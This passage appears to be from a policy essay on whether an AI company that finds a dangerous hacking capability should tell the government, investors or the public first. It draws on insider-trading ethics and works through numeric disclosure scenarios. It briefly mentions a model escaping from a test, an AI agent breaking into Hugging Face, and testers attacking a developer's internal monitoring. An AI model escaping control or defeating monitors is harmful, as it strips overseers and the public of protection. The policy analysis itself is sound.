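2. Owners may use their property, or let others use it, as they like, unless they seriously harm someone.
3. Letting chosen people trade on information seriously harms nobody.
4. So the company may tell whichever investors it likes first, and let them trade.

Truth on the Market's *Henry Manne on Behavioral Finance & Insider Trading* (2006) quotes a list of the people Manne would encourage to trade, from office boys to executives. He would exclude only those barred by contract or another legal duty. His supporters expect the trades to move share prices closer to what the shares are worth. They also expect the right to trade to reward staff who make valuable discoveries. Anderson (2018) also wants to liberalise insider trading law, and tries to answer its defenders on moral as well as economic grounds.

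Moore tests premise 3 with the example of an investor who has told a broker to sell some shares, now at $50, if they reach $60. An insider who knows of a coming takeover buys heavily and pushes the price to $65, which triggers the sale. Two days later the investor could have sold for $80. But when the news is bad, an insider's selling can trigger an investor's sale before the price falls much further, and that investor comes out ahead. So insider trading harms other traders in some cases but not in all.

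Moore's objection about incentives is more serious. People can profit from bad news as easily as from good, so an employee who found that a model's safeguards didn't work could earn more by betting against the company than by fixing them. Making up a rumour is also easier than developing a product. Manne's supporters can reply that a company is free to forbid trades that would hurt it.

Strudler argues that a company could not validly permit such trades, because any contract permitting them would make shareholders pay an unreasonably high price for what they got. He compares them to the buyer in an American case who had agreed to pay about forty times the market price for corn. This seems too strong, because investors who knew about the policy would pay less for the shares, and it is hard to call a price unreasonable when it already reflects the drawback.

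Whoever is right about trades, premise 2 stops the argument from justifying silence. The debate about trades concerns possible harm to other traders and shareholders, but a hospital with vulnerable systems suffers from the company's silence whether or not a fund has traded in the meantime. Under Manne's argument, a company may tell investors first but is given no reason to. He also made an exception for officials, who might hear early, remarking that "government officials are another story".

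### Regulators

The argument for telling a government first depends on what it can do with the warning:

1. Someone who creates a serious danger to others should warn of it if they can do so at reasonable cost.
2. A warning does the most good if it first reaches those who can prevent the harm.
3. A government can prevent harm from a dangerous capability better than investors or the public can.
4. So the company should tell the government first.

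The best-known legal duty to warn comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the university that he intended to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later the patient killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists in this position must take reasonable care to protect the person in danger.

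A company could object to premise 1 that the psychologist knew of a threat to a specific person, while a hacking model threatens nobody in particular. But a driver owes a duty of care to pedestrians he has never met because, as Allen puts it, "the power to harm gives rise to the duty to take care". Our $500 billion company built the model and controls who uses it, so it is more like the driver than the psychologist.

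A more practical objection is that warning officials may harm the company. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, reports that companies fear officials will leak trade secrets or damage their reputations. A company that expects only trouble from finding a dangerous capability may look less hard for one. A law could reduce this problem by requiring companies to test as well as report, and by not punishing them for what they find. Relying on promises has not worked well so far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on their commitments to share risk information with governments and other companies, and seven got 25% or less.

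Premise 2 is hard to dispute. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, defenders have time to prepare only while attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. A government can use that time to check whether other companies' models have the same capability, ask DNA manufacturers to screen orders more carefully, or warn allies.

The proposal includes an imaginary example much like our company's. A developer discovers during training that its model can break into critical infrastructure and tells a government coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA checks the finding and alerts the National Security Council, and federal agencies then work with the developer to find and repair flaws. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks do little damage.

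This assumes that CISA has the staff and access to check the finding, but it still had no access to Mythos two weeks after the launch. Premise 3 is therefore the weakest part of the argument. In the Tarasoff case, the psychologist told the authorities first, and that didn't save Tarasoff. An agency that learns of a flaw in a firewall may only be able to ask the maker to repair it.

Someone who accepts premise 3 can reply that our company doesn't know which hospitals use the firewall, and an agency is better placed to find out. That is a good reason to tell an agency early, but not to make the firewall's maker wait for the agency to act. The argument supports telling defenders first, and a competent government is usually one of them.

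### The public

The public's claim does not depend on being the best at preventing harm:

1. People have a claim to know about a serious risk that someone else imposes on them.
2. A dangerous model can impose such a risk before its release.
3. People who don't know about the risk can't consent to it, object to it or hold anyone accountable for it.
4. So the company should tell the public, and should not give anyone else a long head start without a good reason.

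Premise 2 can hold even while the model is still on the company's computers, because a thief could steal it or it could escape from a test. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was using a model that OpenAI had not disclosed.

The main objection to premise 1 is that the warning itself may increase the risk. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his definitions, distinguishes several kinds. Step-by-step instructions for breaking into a firewall are a data hazard. The idea that a model can find flaws in any firewall is an idea hazard, because it could help someone even without the details. A warning can create an attention hazard even if attackers already know the idea, because it may convince them that the idea is worth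 pursuing.

These hazards justify withholding some information, but not all of it. For example, patients can ask whether their hospital has prepared for an attack without having the instructions for carrying it out. Bostrom notes a common presumption in favour of spreading knowledge. A company that accepts this presumption should have to explain why each thing it withholds is dangerous.

Companies can also reassure people without publishing dangerous details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, suggests that a third party vouch for details too hazardous to print. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range of options, from revealing nothing about an outside review to publishing continuous reports. A company could, for example, confirm that a review took place, publish a rating on a standard scale, or list what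 it plans to fix. Confirming that a review took place is the safest of these, but it gives the public very little information.

Premise 3 also has a problem, because if everyone affected by a risk had to consent to it, one person could veto any new technology. People therefore usually consent through elected representatives. On this view, a company that tells the government has told those who act on the public's behalf.

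That is a fair reply for a few weeks of secrecy, but not for years. Voters can't judge how their representatives handled a warning if they never learn about it. *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* also points out that policymakers often lack critical information that developers have, so the public's representatives may know little more than the public does.

Companies are not close to satisfying the public's claim. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that they disclosed less about their models' risks than about the models' capabilities, with a score of 32% on risks. Only four of the 13 companies both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure would also benefit developers, because a public record gives outsiders a reason to trust developers' later statements.

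### Two kinds of wrong

People often object to insider trading as unfair. If a hospital that learns of a dangerous AI capability too late suffers the same wrong as a trader who does, a rule that works for traders, such as telling everyone at once, should also work for hospitals.

Victor Brudney, an American law professor, argued that people should not trade on advantages that others cannot lawfully overcome by their own effort. *Internalizing Outsider Trading* calls such advantages "unerodable". Anyone can study a released model, but outsiders cannot lawfully test one that a company keeps secret, however hard they work.

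Scheppele (1993), in *It's Just Not Right*, reached a similar rule using a different method. According to Allen, she asks what rule people would accept if they didn't know whether they would be the ones with the secret. Scheppele thinks they would require anyone with a "deep" secret, one the other side has no means of discovering, to reveal it before trading.

Both accounts face objections. Moore describes a visitor to Vermont who pays a farmer $75 for an antique chest worth $2,500 in the city, and suspects most people would not call this unethical. Access to information always takes some effort or money. The farmer could have learned about antiques, just as an investor could in principle have taken a job at the company. Moore concludes that insider trading is wrong mainly because it undermines trust between a company's staff and its shareholders. Allen doubts that traders on a large exchange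 suffer any special harm, since they would have traded at the market price anyway.

Strudler illustrates the difference between the two wrongs with an engineer called Edna. After years of study, Edna discovers a flaw that will soon make the engines of most Toyotas melt. She tells only her brother, and both bet against Toyota's shares. Strudler judges that neither wrongs the people they trade with, because Edna earned her knowledge honestly and was free to share it.

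But Strudler considers only the traders. Some of those engines will presumably melt on a motorway. If Edna could warn the drivers and chooses not to, she does something terrible to them, even though her trade was fair, and she would do them the same wrong if she never bought or sold a share.

Treating investors unequally and failing to warn hospitals also have different remedies. A company that tells nobody about its AI's hacking ability, and stops its staff from trading, treats investors equally but leaves hospitals without a warning. If it instead warns 19 hospitals in confidence, investors know less than the hospitals do, but this hardly matters as long as the hospitals don't trade. The losses also differ, because a fund that makes $1 million by trading early gains about as much as other investors lose, whereas if an attack forces a hospital to cancel surgery, nobody gains anything similar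 to what the patients lose.

*Insider Trading as Private Corruption* (Kim, 2014) defines insider trading as "the use of an entrusted position for self-regarding gain". A review of it on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, describes three harms of such corruption: it tempts managers to make bad decisions, distracts them, and makes investors think the market is rigged. The temptation matters most here because it includes manipulating when news comes out. An executive who can profit until a capability becomes public has a reason to delay telling hospitals about it.

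The corruption theory also fits an official who trades on a company's warning, and Kim has applied it to members of Congress. Langevoort adds in *Informational Cronyism* (2016) that giving family and friends the benefits of one's position may be the most common form of corruption. A chief executive who tips off a friend's fund would be an example. But a company can also fail to warn a hospital out of carelessness, with nobody gaining anything.

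Scheppele's method could also help answer who should learn about dangerous AI capabilities first. If people had to choose a rule without knowing whether they would be an AI company's investor, its chief executive or a patient in a hospital that its model could attack, few would let investors hear two months before the hospital. Allen objected that her result for share trading assumes people dislike risk more than they like the chance of a profit, but that assumption is easier to defend when the risk is to their lives.

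### Four rules for the order

The arguments suggest four rules, none of which exists in law in this form.

| Rule | What the company must do | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Government first | Tell a designated agency within a day of the discovery, before telling anyone else outside | The 2024 coordinator proposal; the one-day deadline is new here |
| Government no later than any investor | Tell the agency no later than the day it tells any investor | New here, modelled on Regulation FD |
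| Everyone at once | Tell nobody outside until it tells the public | New here; extends Regulation FD's principle from investors to everyone |
| Staged disclosure | Follow a different order for existence, claims, evidence and access | New here; borrows from Belfield and from Charnock and colleagues |

The staged rule needs a schedule, because different information is useful and dangerous to different people.

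| What the company shares | Government and evaluators | Investors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: a new model is in safety review | Day 1 | With the public | Day 7 |
| Claim: it can break into well-defended networks | Day 1 | After the government, before they invest, if they agree not to trade or tell others | At release or day 60, whichever is earlier |
| Evidence: results and methods | Day 1 for results; methods as testing requires | A summary, with the claim | A summary, with the claim; attack details after repairs |
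| Access to the model | Testers at once, then defenders they help to choose | Only to defend their own systems | At release, with safeguards |

Early access can expose weaknesses quickly. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. But testers don't always need full information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of information for them, because more information improves the tests but does more damage if it leaks.

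### A private company with a funding round

Suppose our $500 billion company is private and discovers the hacking ability on day 0. A funding round closes on day 10, and the company plans to release the model on day 60. It tells investors on day 9, because taking their money without telling them first would be dishonest. There are 1,000 vulnerable networks, and defenders can repair 15 a day, starting the day the agency learns of the ability.

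| Rule | Agency hears | Investors hear | Public hears | Networks repaired by day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government first | Day 1 | Day 9 | Day 60 | 59 × 15 = 885 |
| Government no later than any investor | Day 9 | Day 9 | Day 60 | 51 × 15 = 765 |
| Everyone at once | Day 9 | Day 9 | Day 9 | 51 × 15 = 765 |
| Staged disclosure | Day 1 | Existence on day 7, claim on day 9 | Existence on day 7, the rest on day 60 | 59 × 15 = 885 |

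Telling the agency on day 9 instead of day 1 leaves 120 more networks open to attack. Waiting until release would leave all 1,000 open. So in this example, having a firm deadline for telling the agency matters more than telling it before investors.

The rule that the government must hear no later than any investor sets no fixed deadline. If the company tells investors nothing, it can wait until day 60 to tell the agency. This gives the company an incentive to be dishonest with both, because keeping the information from investors lets it keep the information from the agency too. The rule also needs a fixed deadline, such as notice to the agency at least 30 days before release.

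Telling everyone at once is the fairest of the rules in one sense, and it gives hospitals the news without relying on an agency to pass it on. But it also tells thieves which company to rob. Suppose the chance that someone steals the model is 0.01% a day while the ability is secret and 0.1% a day once it is public. Between day 9 and day 60, the chance of a theft rises from about 0.5% to

1 − 0.999⁵¹ ≈ 5%.

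A thief might attack networks that defenders have not reached yet. If better security kept the chance of theft low even after an announcement, the case for secrecy would be much weaker.

The government-first rule and staged disclosure lead to the same number of repairs, but staged disclosure tells the public more. People learn on day 7 that a model is in safety review, and they know that the rest is due by day 60 even if the company cancels the release. Under the government-first rule, the company and the agency could agree to keep a cancelled model secret forever. The drawback of staged disclosure is that its categories overlap. People may guess the claim from the day 7 announcement, and companies will argue about whether a test score is a claim or evidence.

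### A listed company

Suppose the company is listed and plans to sell new shares to the public on day 10. It can no longer tell only its investors about the capability, because anyone can read the prospectus and might buy the shares. If the capability is material and leaving it out of the prospectus would mislead buyers, the company has to tell the public by day 10.

The government-first rule and staged disclosure would still give defenders nine days before then, enough to repair 135 networks. Under staged disclosure, the company would have to publish the claim on day 10 instead of day 60, though it could still withhold the attack details. The rule that the government must hear no later than any investor would work no better than telling everyone at once, because the company could tell the agency on the morning it published the prospectus, leaving defenders no head start.

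The company could avoid this conflict by postponing the sale until day 60. If it wanted to raise $20 billion and each year's delay cost 5%, waiting 50 days would cost

$20 billion × 0.05 × 50/365 ≈ $137 million,

or about 0.03% of the company's value. In return, defenders could repair 885 networks before attackers heard anything. The cost would be much higher if the company was about to run out of money, but few companies worth $500 billion are that short of cash.

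People would keep trading the existing shares during those 60 days without knowing about the ability. This is unfair if Scheppele is right, but only slightly so if Allen is. Either way, the company can reduce the unfairness by forbidding everyone who knows about the ability to trade, and it seems a smaller wrong than letting attackers find out before hospitals have prepared.

### A hostile or leaky government

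The government-first rule works badly if the agency leaks. Suppose the company tells the agency on day 1 and an official tells a hedge fund on day 5, after which the news spreads. By then, defenders have had four days to prepare in secret and have repaired 60 networks. That is still a better outcome than under the rule that the government must hear no later than any investor, where the company says nothing until day 9. But the leak would not otherwise have happened, and the fund may trade before the public knows.

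Staged disclosure limits the damage from a leak, because officials who test the model on the company's computers can reveal what it can do but can't leak the model itself or all the methods. If the company discovers a leak on day 5, it should publish the claim immediately rather than wait until day 60.

A hostile government is worse than a leaky one because it might want the model for its own attacks, or use the warning as an excuse to punish the company or help a competitor. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests that governments give credible signals that they won't turn a capability against others, but outsiders would struggle to check such a promise. If the government is hostile, the government-first rule is the worst of the four, because for eight days the only outsiders who know about the capability are the hostile agency and the people it chooses to tell.

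Telling everyone at once protects best against this, because no one gets the news in private. That may be worth the higher risk of theft if the government itself is the most likely attacker. Requiring the company to tell the government no later than any investor helps only if the company tells no investors, and in that case hospitals hear nothing either.

Under staged disclosure, the company could send the first warning to an independent evaluator, the makers of vulnerable software or a friendlier government if the usual agency is hostile. But if the company decides which agencies are hostile, it could apply the label to any regulator it dislikes. A safer version, also original to this report, would name two recipients in advance, the federal agency and state office suggested earlier. The company would have to tell both that the model exists and what it can do. It could refuse an agency access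 to the model only if an outside evaluator agreed, and neither recipient could postpone public disclosure on its own.

Two recipients are more likely to leak than one. A national government may also be able to override a state office or order everyone to stay silent. To prepare for that, the company could give evaluators in more than one country a dated copy of its warning, without the attack details, before telling the agency. Strictly, this would break the government-first rule, but it would make the warning much harder for a hostile government to suppress.
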